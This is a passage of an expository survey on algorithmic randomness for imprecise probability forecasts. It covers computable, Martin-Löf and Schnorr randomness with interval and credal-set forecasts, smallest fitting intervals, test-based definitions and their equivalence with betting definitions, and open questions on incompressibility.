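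This last argument, if it succeeds, shows only that randomness *may* be imprecise, and that a theory restricted to exact forecasts covers a special case. To call randomness "inherently" imprecise, as the title does, also requires paths that exact forecasts cannot handle. That claim rests on the theorem, which applies only to computable systems. De Cooman and colleagues gave their overview for the 2021 ISIPTA conference the neutral title *Randomness and Imprecision*. They wrote there that imprecision "can't always be explained away" by oversimplification, again with computable systems as the comparison.

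Because of the equivalence results, the claim depends on this condition, as Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman acknowledged in 2021. In 2022 they conceded that constant intervals may seem unnecessary on purely theoretical grounds. They wrote that to keep the claim, they need only explain why non-computable forecasting systems are unsatisfactory, "and even fairly useless".

They explain this with a statistician who has the first n outcomes of a path and wants a forecasting system for which the whole path is random. She has to use an algorithm, and its output must have a finite description. She cannot learn the system that predicts every outcome correctly, because that amounts to knowing the path in advance. She cannot learn or even approximate the switching system, because no algorithm can reproduce h. But the interval [0.3, 0.7] consists of two numbers, which she has a reasonable prospect of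 estimating.

The data would never favour one switching system over another, because almost every sequence of coin flips can serve as h, and all the resulting systems have the same random paths as the interval. Choosing one adds infinitely many details to the model, and no bet that an algorithm could place would test them.

The statistical argument justifies using intervals, but it is about what people can learn, whereas the title is about randomness itself. De Cooman and De Bock adopted a definition that does not require Forecaster to be computable, so they cannot use it to exclude ψ or the switching system. In 2022 the three authors explicitly set aside the question of whether non-computable models are defensible on philosophical or theoretical grounds. However, most classical work on randomness tests paths only against computable probability measures, and by that standard the theorem shows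 that exact probabilities do not suffice.

The switching system is a weak challenge to the title, since its forecasts are exact only in form. A more serious challenge is ψ, the system from which de Cooman and De Bock obtained their own examples. Anyone who could consult ψ would know the chance of a 1 at each toss, would be right about it in the long run, and could win money from a Forecaster who traded at a single computable price. For such a person, the paths in the theorem are ordinary random paths with exact probabilities. Only people or machines that have to calculate their forecasts need an interval for these paths.

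The evidence therefore supports the claim that some random paths require intervals if forecasts have to be computable. The milder title comes closer to this than the one de Cooman and De Bock chose, although it would also need the word "computable" to be correct. By 2022 they and Persiau were describing the result in much the same way, as a conflict between precision and computability. Some random paths require either imprecise forecasts or precise ones that no algorithm can produce.

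## More than two outcomes and the smallest fitting interval, 2020 to 2026

When the only outcomes are 0 and 1, a single number determines a probability distribution, so an interval describes every credal set. For a die, a distribution is a list of six numbers that add up to 1, and a set of such lists can have many shapes. In *Computable randomness is about more than probabilities* (2020), Persiau, De Bock and De Cooman extended computable randomness to paths with any finite number of possible outcomes at each step, replacing intervals with credal sets.

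Forecaster now assigns a credal set to every situation s, and L_s(f) and U_s(f) are the smallest and largest expected values of a gamble f over that set. As before, Sceptic can choose f if U_s(f) ≤ 0, and her capital is a supermartingale if it changes only through such gambles.

*A path is computably random for a forecasting system if no computable non-negative supermartingale for that system grows without bound on it.*

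With two outcomes, this is de Cooman and De Bock's definition. A credal set *fits* a path if the path is computably random for the system that assigns that set to every situation.

### Three coins tossed in turn

An example in the 2020 paper has three outcomes, A, B and C, and three distributions. Each distribution gives probability 1/2 to two of the outcomes and 0 to the third. The gamble f in the table pays 1 on A, −2 on B and 3 on C.

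| Coin | Faces | Expected value of f |
|---|---|---|
| first | B and C | 1/2 |
| second | A and C | 2 |
| third | A and B | −1/2 |

The credal set consists of these three distributions and all their mixtures. It contains exactly the distributions that give no outcome a probability above 1/2. A gamble's smallest and largest expected values over the set each occur at one of the three distributions, so L(f) = −1/2 and U(f) = 2.

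Sceptic can bet half her capital on B, so that she has 1.5 times as much after a B and half as much after an A or a C. Her expected gain is zero under the first and third coins and negative under the second, so Forecaster offers this bet.

Suppose someone produces a path by tossing the three coins in turn. Each outcome has a long-run frequency of 1/3, so the only single distribution that could fit the path gives 1/3 to each. But Sceptic can beat that forecast with certainty. Before each toss she spends all her capital on tickets that pay 1 if the next coin lands on either of its faces. Each ticket costs 2/3 and always wins, so her capital grows by a factor of 1.5 per toss and reaches about 3,325 times its starting value after twenty tosses.

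The credal set of the three coins does fit the path with probability one, because it contains the distribution of every coin. It is also the smallest credal set that fits. If we select every third toss, the same coin makes all the selected tosses, and the average payoff of any gamble on them tends to its expected value under that coin. If a fitting credal set did not contain the coin's distribution, some gamble's lower expectation over the set would exceed its long-run average payoff, and Sceptic could exploit the difference. Persiau and colleagues prove the same for any finite number of computable distributions used in rotation.

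### One interval per outcome is not enough

The set of distributions that give no outcome more than 1/2 can be described with three intervals, one for each outcome, but some credal sets cannot. Suppose that A has probability 0.6 at odd places and 0.2 at even places, and that B and C always share the rest equally. For a path that is random for these forecasts, the smallest fitting credal set is the line segment between the distributions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). B and C are equally likely under every distribution in this set, which separate intervals for the three outcomes cannot express.

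The corresponding intervals are [0.2, 0.6] for A and [0.2, 0.4] for both B and C. They also allow the distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), under which C is twice as likely as B. A source with this distribution produces paths that fit the intervals but not the smaller set. Against the smaller set, Sceptic can bet a third of her capital on C against B. Her capital stays the same after an A, and is multiplied by 4/3 after a C and by 2/3 after a B. This bet is fair whenever B and C are equally likely. After 1,000 outcomes with 400 Cs and 200 Bs, she has about 570 trillion times her starting capital. Forecaster would not offer this bet if he gave only the three intervals.

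### What carries over

Most of the binary theory needs only small changes. Every forecasting system has at least one random path, every path is random for the vacuous system, and a larger credal set fits whenever a smaller one does. The frequency theorem now concerns averages. If a credal set fits a path, for any gamble f and any selection rule that picks infinitely many places, the running average of f at those places stays between L(f) and U(f), up to an error that tends to zero. On the three-coin path the average of f is 2/3 overall, but the rules that select every third toss give the two extremes, −1/2 and 2.

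Persiau and colleagues also showed that the definition hardly depends on which computable strategies Sceptic may use. For instance, it makes no difference whether her capital must tend to infinity or only be unbounded. Given a strategy with unbounded capital, she divides her starting money into shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and copies the strategy with each. She stops betting with the k-th share once the strategy's capital reaches 2^k, and gives away any excess, so that share stays worth exactly 1. As the strategy's capital passes 2, 4, 8 and so on, she collects more shares worth 1 each, so her total capital tends to infinity even if the strategy later loses nearly everything.

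It also doesn't matter if her capital must always be a fraction that an algorithm computes exactly. Persiau and colleagues used this fact to prove their main result.

### The smallest interval for one gamble

With two outcomes, the intersection of any two fitting intervals is also a fitting interval, because Sceptic can keep separate accounts for her bets on 1 and on 0. Bets on three outcomes no longer fall into two kinds, so Persiau and colleagues first considered a single gamble f.

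A path is computably random for f and the interval [a, b] if some credal set that fits the path gives f the lower expectation a and the upper expectation b. Since larger credal sets also fit, this is equivalent to the path being fitted by the set of all distributions that give f an expected value between a and b. Against that set, Sceptic's only useful bets are to buy f at price b or sell it at price a. Doing both at once would only cost her the difference. Her bets therefore again fall into two kinds, with f replacing the ticket on 1, and she can again use two accounts.

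An algorithm has to recognise which account a bet belongs to. It can always compare two fractions it computes exactly, but it cannot always compare two numbers it can only approximate. Persiau and colleagues write that they could not find the proof for quite a while, until they had shown that fractions suffice.

It follows that any two intervals that fit the path for the gamble f overlap in a third that does. The intersection of all of them is an interval [L*(f), U*(f)], and

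*the path is computably random for f and every interval in f's range that extends beyond [L\*(f), U\*(f)] at both ends, however slightly.*

The path is thus "almost" random for f and [L*(f), U*(f)], and no smaller interval has this property. As with two outcomes, only some paths are also random for the interval itself. The lower and upper ends can again be checked separately, because an interval fits if its lower end is a possible lower end and its upper end is a possible upper end.

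On the earlier path, where the probability of A alternates between 0.6 and 0.2, a gamble that pays 3 on A, 1 on B and −1 on C has an expected value of 1.8 at odd places and 0.6 at even places, so its smallest interval is [0.6, 1.8]. A gamble that pays 1 on B and −1 on C has the smallest interval [0, 0]. Some gambles therefore have an exact expectation on this path, even though no single distribution fits it. Persiau and colleagues wanted to develop algorithms that estimate such intervals from finite data.

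### All gambles at once

The path whose forecasts close in on 1/2 shows that a path need not have a smallest fitting credal set that covers all gambles. Persiau and colleagues therefore conjectured that every path is *almost* computably random for a unique smallest credal set, but left the proof to later work.

One obstacle is the rule for sums, which L* must obey to be a lower expectation. Suppose that, on some path, Sceptic cannot get rich by buying only tickets on A at 0.4 or only tickets on B at 0.4. A ticket on "A or B" is worth the same as one ticket of each kind, so the rule requires that she cannot get rich by buying tickets on "A or B" at any price above 0.8.

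Using two accounts does not prove this directly. Suppose she buys one ticket on "A or B" at 0.8 for each unit of capital. An A or a B then multiplies her capital by 1.2. If she instead buys the A ticket from one account and the B ticket from another, an A multiplies the first account by 1.6 and the second by 0.6. The product of the two accounts is multiplied by 0.96, so it falls when her original capital rises.

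Smaller stakes repair the argument in this example. At a price of 0.81, let her buy x tickets on "A or B" per unit of capital. After an A or a B, her capital is multiplied by 1 + 0.19x, and the product of the two accounts by

(1 + 0.6x)(1 − 0.4x) = 1 + 0.2x − 0.24x²,

which is at least as large if x is no more than 1/24. After a C, the product also does better. She can cut every stake to a thirtieth, which brings x below this limit, and her capital will still be at least the thirtieth root of what it would have been. It therefore still grows without bound wherever the original strategy succeeds, and so must one of the accounts, which contradicts the assumption. The argument makes the conjecture plausible, but it covers only one pair of gambles, and the conjecture concerns all bets against the smallest set at once.

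Persiau does not mention the conjecture in the 2025 summary of the thesis, but reports that another binary result extends to any finite number of outcomes. Under that result, there are always paths that are random for a forecasting system with credal sets but not for any computable precise forecasting system.

### Six notions of randomness

If a path is random for an exact probability under any notion of randomness, that probability equals the limiting frequency of 1s. For exact probabilities, two notions can therefore differ only on whether the path is random. With intervals, every path is random for [0,1] under every notion, so two notions can differ only on which intervals fit.

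In 2021, Persiau and colleagues returned to binary paths and studied this question for six notions of randomness. Four are the betting notions. The other two, Church randomness and weak Church randomness, require only that the long-run frequencies of 1s among the places chosen by selection rules stay in the interval. Weak Church randomness considers only rules that depend on a place's position in the path.

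They call a path *almost random* for an interval I if it is random for every interval that extends beyond I at both ends, however slightly. (An end at 0 or 1 stays where it is.) For example, suppose a path is random for exactly those intervals [p, q] with p < 1/3 and q ≥ 2/3. The path is then almost random for [1/3, 2/3], but not random for it. Once we know the smallest interval for which a path is almost random, the only intervals still in doubt are those that share an end with it.

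| Notion | Is there a smallest interval? |
|---|---|
| Martin-Löf | open in general; the path is almost random for one if it is random for a computable precise system |
| weak Martin-Löf, computable, Schnorr | always, and the path is almost random for it |
| Church, weak Church | always, and the path is random for it |

For the two Church notions, the smallest interval runs from the lowest to the highest value to which the frequencies keep returning under any rule, or to the limits of these values if there is no lowest or highest. For the three notions in the middle row, the overlap result implies that a smallest interval exists. Let [p, q] be the intersection of all fitting intervals. We can choose one fitting interval with a lower end as close to p as we like, and one with an upper end as close to q as we like. Their overlap fits, so every interval that extends beyond [p, q] at both ends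 fits too.

### When the smallest intervals coincide

Persiau and colleagues proved that if a path is Martin-Löf random for a computable precise forecasting system φ, the smallest interval that fits it is the same for Martin-Löf, weak Martin-Löf, computable and Church randomness. The endpoints of this interval are the lowest and highest values to which φ's forecasts keep returning along the path.

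The interval cannot be narrower, because a selection rule can pick the places where φ's forecast is close to its lowest recurring value, and the frequency of 1s at those places follows the forecasts. The same works for the highest value. The interval also need not be wider. If it is extended slightly beyond both values, only finitely many forecasts along the path lie outside it. As with the path whose forecasts approach 1/2, a strategy that made Sceptic rich against the extended interval would therefore make her rich against φ too, if she divided her capital by a fixed number each time a forecast fell outside.

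If φ's forecasts depend only on the position in the sequence, the smallest intervals are the same for all six notions. The selection rules in the proof then also depend only on the position, so they are allowed for weak Church randomness as well.

Without that condition, weak Church randomness can give a much narrower interval. Suppose a 1 has probability 0.8 after a 1 and 0.2 after a 0, as in Dawid's example of rainy and dry days. A rule that selects places only by their position in the sequence cannot use the previous outcome. The frequency of 1s at the places it selects tends to 1/2 with probability one, so the smallest interval for weak Church randomness is the single probability 1/2. For the other five notions it is [0.2, 0.8]. Even against [0.4, 0.6], Sceptic can bet that each outcome will repeat the last one. If she multiplies her capital by 1.4 when she is right and by 0.4 when she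 is wrong, being right 80 times in 100 increases it about 5,400-fold.

### Paths on which the notions differ

The smallest fitting interval can differ widely between notions of randomness, as the path that Wang built to criticise Schnorr randomness shows. This path is Schnorr random for 1/2, so its smallest interval for Schnorr randomness is that single number. But a selection rule selects the subsequence 1111... from it, so for Church randomness, and therefore for computable randomness, every fitting interval contains [1/2, 1].

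The path whose forecasts converge to 1/2 is Church random for 1/2 but not computably random for 1/2, so by the classical standard these two notions differ on it just as Schnorr and computable randomness differ on Wang's path. In terms of intervals, the difference almost disappears, because the path is almost computably random for 1/2. Intervals therefore show how far apart two notions are on a path, not only whether they differ.

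Computable and Martin-Löf randomness can also differ widely in which intervals fit the same path. Persiau and colleagues proved that for every interval strictly between 0 and 1, such as [0.01, 0.99], some path is computably random for 1/2 but not Martin-Löf random for that interval. Their construction adapts an idea of Schnorr's.

The first is a single strategy T against [0.01, 0.99]. An algorithm can list all programs that approximate betting factors from below, ignoring any increase that would violate Forecaster's prices. T divides Sceptic's capital among all the resulting strategies. Its capital is lower semicomputable and grows without bound on every path where the capital of one of those strategies does. T therefore succeeds on every path that an algorithm can produce, since no interval strictly between 0 and 1 fits such a path.

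The other ingredient is a way to keep strategies against the forecast 1/2 from winning. Given finitely many computable strategies, we can add up their capital with suitable weights. In every situation, at least one of the two outcomes does not increase this sum, and an algorithm can always choose such an outcome.

The construction combines these in stages:

1. Start with one computable strategy against 1/2, and let the algorithm choose outcomes that keep its capital from rising. If this continued forever, an algorithm would have produced the path, so T would grow without bound. Stop when T reaches 1.
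2. Add a further computable strategy to the sum. After n tosses its capital is at most 2^n, so a small enough weight keeps its contribution tiny. Continue with outcomes that do not increase the new sum until T reaches 2.
3. Go on in the same way with one more strategy at each stage, until T reaches 3, then 4, and so on.

On the resulting path T grows without bound, so the path is not Martin-Löf random for [0.01, 0.99]. The weighted sum never exceeds 2, so every computable strategy against 1/2 stays bounded, and the path is computably random for 1/2. Each stretch of the path follows some program, but the path keeps switching programs. T in effect bets on all programs at once, while each computable strategy eventually fails to keep up with the switches. No algorithm produces the whole path, because none can list exactly the strategies that the construction uses.

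This path is also relevant to the open question about Martin-Löf randomness. Because its smallest interval for computable randomness is 1/2, it cannot be Martin-Löf random for any computable precise system. If it has a smallest interval for Martin-Löf randomness, that interval must contain other values besides 1/2. If [0, 0.99] and [0.01, 1] both turned out to fit the path in the Martin-Löf sense, their overlap would not, so the intervals that fit a path would not always form a filter.

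Persiau and colleagues concluded that, for paths that are random for a computable precise system, the notions are in some respects "not that different". They consider this condition mild because only computable systems are of practical use. It is also mild because a source with computable exact probabilities will, with probability one, produce a path that meets it. One should not expect such a source to produce Wang's path or the one just described.

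But the condition excludes the paths that de Cooman and De Bock built to show that some randomness requires intervals, which are the paths for which the theory matters most. The smallest intervals for the four betting notions still coincide on these paths, because each equals the interval from which the construction starts. The theorems on coinciding intervals do not explain this agreement or show whether it extends to the two Church notions.

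In 2021 it was also open whether the smallest intervals of all six notions can differ from one another. For example, the construction above does not separate Martin-Löf from weak Martin-Löf randomness, because an algorithm may be unable to approximate the factors by which T's capital changes. A follow-up article, whose title begins *A comparative study of the smallest probability intervals*, appeared in the *Journal of Computer and System Sciences*. The MaRDI portal's list of Floris Persiau's publications dates it to 11 February 2026.

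## Statistical tests in place of betting, 2023 to 2025

The notions of randomness compared so far rely on bets or frequencies, but Martin-Löf's original definition for exact probabilities uses neither. Under that definition, a path is random if it avoids every effectively null set, meaning one that an algorithm can cover with situations of arbitrarily small total probability. De Cooman and colleagues extended the definition to interval forecasts in an article released in 2023 and published in *Information and Computation* in 2025. They also gave conditions under which the definitions based on tests and on bets give the same random paths.

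### Why the probabilities of situations no longer add up

Under interval forecasts, the upper probability of a single situation is still a product with one factor per toss. The factor is the upper end of the forecast if the outcome is a 1, and 1 minus the lower end if it is a 0. If Forecaster always gives [0.4, 0.6], the factor is 0.6 for either outcome, so every situation of length n has upper probability 0.6^n. The eight situations of length three each have upper probability 0.216, and these add up to 1.728, although exactly one of the situations must occur.

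One therefore has to calculate the upper probability of a set of situations for the set as a whole, working backwards through the tree. For example, under [0.4, 0.6], the event "at least two 1s in three tosses" is certain if the first two tosses are both 1s and impossible if they are both 0s. If they differ, the event depends on the last toss and has upper probability 0.6. At each earlier situation, one takes the upper expectation of the two values that can follow.

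| Outcomes so far | Upper probability of the event | Tickets on a 1 that Sceptic buys |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.648 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 10 or 01 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.6·0.84 + 0.4·0.36 = 0.648. The last column shows how Sceptic can turn this amount into the payoff. She starts with 0.648 and buys 0.48 tickets at 0.6 each, which leaves her with 0.84 after a 1 and 0.36 after a 0. By continuing in this way, she ends with 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

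Adding the separate upper probabilities of the situations 11, 101 and 011 would give 0.792 instead. The gap is much larger for longer records. The upper probability of at least 70 ones in 100 tosses is about 0.025, but the separate upper probabilities of the roughly 5 × 10^25 strings that meet this condition add up to about 3,250.

If the forecasting system is computable and the set of situations is finite, an algorithm can do the backward calculation to any accuracy. De Cooman and colleagues call this their "Workhorse Lemma", and most of their proofs depend on it.

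### Tests for interval forecasts

In a *Martin-Löf test* for a forecasting system φ, a single algorithm lists the situations in each of the sets A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and the upper probability that a path goes through A_n is at most 2^(−n). A path fails the test if it goes through every A_n, and it is *Martin-Löf test random* for φ if it fails no such test.

Statisticians would call φ a composite hypothesis, because many precise systems are compatible with it. The upper probability of A_n is its largest probability under any of these systems, so a region counts as improbable only if it is improbable under all of them.

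A *Schnorr test* has to meet two further conditions. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a given situation belongs to A_n. For every N, it must also be able to compute a length ℓ such that the paths that first enter A_n at length ℓ or later have upper probability at most 2^(−N).

Schnorr, who considered only the fair coin, required instead that the probability of A_n be computable. With exact computable forecasts the two requirements are equivalent, because subtracting the probability of the part already listed from that of the whole gives the probability of the remainder. This does not hold for upper probabilities. Under [0.4, 0.6], the set {10, 01} has upper probability 0.6 and the situation 10 has upper probability 0.36. The difference is 0.24, but the remaining situation 01 has upper probability 0.36. De Cooman and colleagues therefore put the bound on the remainder into the definition.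 They show that this bound still makes the upper probability of each A_n computable if φ is computable.

### From a winning strategy to a test

Suppose that Sceptic's capital T, a lower semicomputable test supermartingale, grows without bound on a path. Let A_n be the set of situations in which T exceeds 2^n. The path goes through every A_n. An algorithm can list the situations in A_n by approximating T from below, because the approximation eventually exceeds 2^n wherever T does. It remains to show that A_n has upper probability at most 2^(−n).

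Under an exact forecasting system, the probabilities of the situations in which Sceptic's capital first exceeds 2^n add up to at most 2^(−n), because these probabilities, each multiplied by her capital there, add up to at most 1. This argument fails for interval forecasts because the upper probabilities of mutually exclusive situations can add up to more than 1. If every forecast is the same interval of width 0.2, for example, the upper probabilities of the situations of length three add up to 1.728.

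The replacement is a betting argument that goes back to Ville, and de Cooman and De Bock had already used it to show that almost all paths are random. Sceptic scales her strategy down to a starting capital of 2^(−n) and stops betting once the original strategy would have more than 2^n. She ends with more than 1 on every path through A_n, so the upper probability of A_n is at most 2^(−n).

The argument makes no assumption about the forecasts, so for every forecasting system, a Martin-Löf test random path is also Martin-Löf random in the betting sense. The corresponding result holds for Schnorr randomness, with A_n now containing the situations in which Sceptic's capital has reached her benchmark and the benchmark is at least 2^n. Paths that enter A_n late do so when the benchmark is already high, so they have a small upper probability, as a Schnorr test requires.

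### From a test to a winning strategy

The converse is harder to prove. For exact probabilities, Sceptic can buy a separate ticket on each situation in A_n, and by additivity the tickets together cost no more than the probability of A_n. With intervals, separate tickets can cost far too much, as in the example of the strings with at least 70 ones, where they cost 3,250 in total.

De Cooman and colleagues let her buy one ticket on the whole of A_n. Let u_n(s) be the upper probability, in situation s, that the path goes through A_n. By the backward calculation, u_n(s) is exactly the upper expectation of its next value, so it is a supermartingale. It starts at no more than 2^(−n) and equals 1 once the path has entered A_n. Sceptic holds half a ticket for every n, so her capital is

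W(s) = ½·[u₀(s) + u₁(s) + u₂(s) + ...],

which is at most 1 at the start. Once the path has gone through A₀, A₁, ..., A_N, her capital is at least (N + 1)/2, so it tends to infinity on every path that fails the test.

W is a supermartingale because the upper expectation of a sum is never more than the sum of the upper expectations. This inequality holds for interval probabilities, and the proof does not need the equality that exact probabilities would give. An algorithm can approximate W from below. At any stage it has found only finitely many situations in each A_n, and it can compute their upper probability by working backwards. This upper probability can only rise as the algorithm finds more situations.

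The proof requires the forecasts to be computable and *non-degenerate*, meaning that no forecast is exactly 0 or 1. An interval such as [0, 0.1] is allowed. Under [0.4, 0.6], the price of a ticket can grow by a factor of at most 5/3 per toss, so W stays finite, at most (5/3)^n after n tosses. If a forecast is exactly 0, W can become infinite in one toss, which de Cooman and De Bock's definition forbids. The theorem therefore excludes cases such as their example of a path that starts with a 1 after the forecast 0, where betting and tests give different results.

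The result is that

*for every computable, non-degenerate forecasting system, a path is Martin-Löf random exactly when it is Martin-Löf test random.*

The same theorem holds for Schnorr randomness, but there Sceptic's capital must be computable and pass a computable benchmark. She does this by buying more tickets on later entries. For each k and n, she buys 2^k tickets that pay only if the path enters A_n at length L(k) or later. The bound on the remainder lets an algorithm choose L(k) so large that these tickets cost at most 2^(−k) for all n together. If the path enters A_n at length ℓ, the tickets for the largest k with L(k) ≤ ℓ are worth 2^k, which is a computable function of ℓ.

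The path must also enter the sets later and later, and this again follows from non-degeneracy. Under [0.4, 0.6] a situation of length ℓ has upper probability 0.6^ℓ, so A₁₀, whose upper probability is at most 1/1,024, contains no situation shorter than fourteen tosses.

### Forecasts that no algorithm can compute

The theorem fails without computable forecasts. A counterexample is the switching system, which uses hidden fair coin flips to choose between the forecasts 0.3 and 0.7. Paths from a coin with bias 0.3 are random for this system in the betting sense.

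A test shows that such a path is not random for the forecasts. Let A_n contain every situation of length at least K + 140n in which at most 40% of the outcomes are 1s. The average forecast tends to 0.5, so it stays above 0.45 from some toss onwards. After that, the probability of so few 1s after m tosses is at most e^(−0.005m). If K is large enough, the total probability of A_n is therefore at most 2^(−n). An algorithm can list these sets using only K, without the hidden flips. On a path from the coin with bias 0.3, the frequency of 1s eventually stays below 40%, so the path goes through every A_n.

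A betting strategy has to respect Forecaster's price in every situation, whereas a test only has to be improbable as a whole. As a result, the switching system has the same random paths as the interval [0.3, 0.7] under the betting definition but fewer under the test definition, because the paths from the coin with bias 0.3 are test random for the interval but not for the system.

### Tests for a whole class of measures

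Alexander Shen pointed out to De Cooman and colleagues that Levin had already tested paths against a set of probabilities in 1973, and a referee asked them to work out the connection. *Randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011), which Shen coauthored, develops Levin's theory, now known as *uniform randomness*.

Levin's tests are functions rather than sequences of sets. A test t assigns to each path a number between 0 and infinity, which an algorithm can approximate from below. A large value indicates many regularities in the path. The test's designer may count anything as a regularity, but the expected value of t must be at most 1, which limits how many paths can score highly. A path is random if every such test gives it a finite value.

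For a single computable measure, Bienvenu and colleagues show that this definition is equivalent to Martin-Löf's. If t has expected value at most 1, the paths on which it exceeds 2^n have probability at most 2^(−n). Conversely, given a Martin-Löf test, the expected number of its sets that a path enters is bounded, because the probabilities 2^(−n) have a finite sum.

Statisticians have since put the idea to practical use. An *e-variable* is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis, so it is one of Levin's tests without the computability requirement. Potapov and Kalnishkan (2026), in *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes*, trace e-variables back to Levin. They explain that a running product of e-variables on independent batches of data is a supermartingale, so a statistician may stop collecting data at any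 time.

For a class of measures, the expected value of t must be at most 1 under every measure in the class. Levin's theory works with *effectively compact* classes because an algorithm that builds a universal test has to check such a bound for infinitely many measures at once. A finite list of conditions, such as "the probability of the situation 01 is between 0.2 and 0.3", describes a set of measures. A class is effectively compact if it is compact and an algorithm can list all the finite collections of such sets that together cover it. If a bound holds strictly for every measure in the class, a finite computation will then confirm it.

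The measures of all precise systems compatible with a computable interval system form a class of this kind, because an algorithm can eventually recognise every measure outside the class. Suppose that Forecaster always says [0.4, 0.6] and that a measure gives the situation 1 probability 0.5 and the situation 11 probability 0.35. After a first 1, a second 1 then has probability 0.7, which is above the upper bound of 0.6. An algorithm can detect this from approximate values, since if the probability of 1 is below 0.51 and that of 11 is above 0.34, their ratio is above 0.66. For every measure outside the class, approximate values similarly reveal a conditional probability outside its interval in some situation that has positive probability.

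De Cooman and colleagues proved that, for a computable forecasting system, a path is Martin-Löf test random exactly when it is uniformly random for the class of compatible measures. This holds even if some forecasts are exactly 0 or 1. The two notions agree because the upper probability of A_n, the nth set in a test, is the largest probability that any compatible measure gives it. Bounding the upper probability therefore bounds the probability under every compatible measure, and vice versa.

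### What betting can and cannot detect

For computable, non-degenerate interval systems, uniform randomness thus gains a betting interpretation. A path is uniformly random for the class exactly when Sceptic cannot grow rich by betting at the interval's prices. The interval also makes the class easier to handle, since one backward calculation replaces a search through all the measures.

Not every effectively compact class comes from an interval system. The standard counterexample is the class of all *Bernoulli* measures, one for each coin with a constant bias p. An interval system that includes them all must contain every p between 0 and 1 in every situation, so it is vacuous and every path is random for it. Bienvenu and colleagues show that a path passes the uniform test for the Bernoulli class only if it is random for some fixed p, provided that the tests have access to p.

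The path whose forecasts alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 shows the difference. Under any coin with a fixed bias, the frequencies of 1s at 1,000 odd places and 1,000 even places differ by 0.2 or more with probability below 10^(−17). On the alternating path they differ by about 0.4, so a test for the Bernoulli class rejects the path.

No gambler could do the same by betting on one toss after another at prices that are fair or unfavourable under every fixed coin. Only the bets that Forecaster offers under the vacuous forecast [0,1] meet this condition, and the gambler never gains from them. Tests can therefore handle hypotheses such as "the bias is unknown but constant", which forecasts for single tosses cannot express because an interval only limits the range in which the probability may vary.

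One can recover the bias of a fixed coin from any path that is random for it, because the bias is the path's limiting frequency. Bernoulli measures are separated in an effective way, and Bienvenu and colleagues show that for such classes it makes no difference whether the tests have access to the measure. The measures compatible with an interval overlap, and for them access can matter a great deal, as the switching system shows.

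The universal test for a class of measures takes the smallest value given by the universal tests for the individual measures. Potapov and Kalnishkan recount a known result that, for strings of n tosses, a single coin can replace the whole Bernoulli class, up to a constant factor. The coin's bias is whichever of about √n fixed candidates is closest to the observed frequency. For 62 ones in 100 tosses, this bias is about 0.65, since the neighbouring candidate is 0.5. They prove similar results for other families, some of which are not closed and so fall outside Levin's original setting. These other families include Poisson and normal distributions.

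### One test that decides every case

Universal Martin-Löf tests also exist for interval forecasts. De Cooman and colleagues show that for every computable forecasting system, a single Martin-Löf test rejects exactly the paths that are not test random.

An algorithm can list all programs that produce sequences of sets of situations, but most of these sequences are not tests because the upper probabilities of their sets are too large. The algorithm therefore trims the sets. As it runs a program, it estimates the upper probability of the situations found so far for the n-th set, with an error of at most ¼·2^(−n). It accepts a new situation only if the estimate with that situation included is at most ¾·2^(−n), so the trimmed set has upper probability at most 2^(−n). Trimming leaves a sequence unchanged if its n-th set has upper probability at most ½·2^(−n) for every n. Dropping the first set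 of any test and renumbering the rest gives such a sequence.

The trimmed tests can now be merged into a universal test, whose n-th set is the union of set n + 1 of the first trimmed test, set n + 2 of the second, set n + 3 of the third, and so on. The upper probabilities of these sets add up to at most 2^(−n), and the upper probability of their union is no larger. The bound on the union again uses subadditivity, together with the fact that the upper probability of a growing union is the limit of the upper probabilities of its finite parts.

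If the forecasts are also non-degenerate, buying tickets on the sets of the universal test gives a single lower semicomputable test supermartingale that tends to infinity on every path that is not Martin-Löf random, and on no others. Unlike with the combined strategy in the proof that almost all paths are random, an algorithm can approximate this strategy's capital from below. So when Forecaster gives the interval [0.4, 0.6] at every toss, one such strategy succeeds on every path where any other does.

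### The missing definition by incompressibility

For exact probabilities there is one more way to define the same random paths, by the length of the shortest program that prints their initial segments. In an article that first appeared in 1984, Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, measures how far a string x is from random for a measure μ by the *deficiency*

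|ln μ(x)| − K(x),

where K(x) is the complexity of x, in the same logarithmic units. For a fair coin and with lengths in bits, this is n − K(x), the number of bits that the best program saves. A path is random for a computable μ if the deficiency of its initial segments stays bounded.

In April 2025 Persiau called it an open question whether such a definition is possible for interval forecasts. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one.

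Replacing μ(x) with the upper or lower probability of x does not give a suitable deficiency for intervals. Under [0.4, 0.6], every string of length n has upper probability 0.6^n, so the deficiency in bits is about 0.74n − K(x). A coin with bias 0.75 produces strings whose complexity is about 0.81n, so its paths would count as random for [0.4, 0.6], even though Sceptic can win an unbounded amount on them by betting on 1s. The lower probability is 0.4^n, which gives a deficiency of about 1.32n − K(x). Since K(x) exceeds n by at most a logarithmic amount, this grows without bound on every path, and not even fair coin tosses would be random.

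As with the tests, the problem is that the upper probabilities of single situations give too little information about sets of situations. For a precise computable p, the universal betting strategy is essentially a ratio r(s)/p(s), where r(s) measures how easily a program can produce s and does not depend on the forecasts. With an interval there is no single p to divide by. A test supermartingale for [0.4, 0.6] has to stay below a constant multiple of r(s)/p(s) for every compatible computable p, and the constant may depend on p.

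A path is uniformly random for an interval's class of measures when it is random for some measure in the class, even when the tests have access to that measure. One could therefore require the path to be incompressible for that measure, by programs that also have access to it. This definition would probably pick out the right paths, but it would reintroduce an exact probability for every toss, possibly one that no algorithm can compute, and it would not give a formula in terms of the interval alone.

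## Randomness judged only on the forecasts made, 2010 to 2024

Suppose that each day a weather forecaster announces an interval for the probability of rain the next day, such as [0.2, 0.4]. After thirty days he has made thirty forecasts. A forecasting system for the same period contains more than a billion, because it needs a forecast after every sequence of wet and dry days that could have occurred. The forecaster has not said what he would have announced after the other sequences, and may not know.

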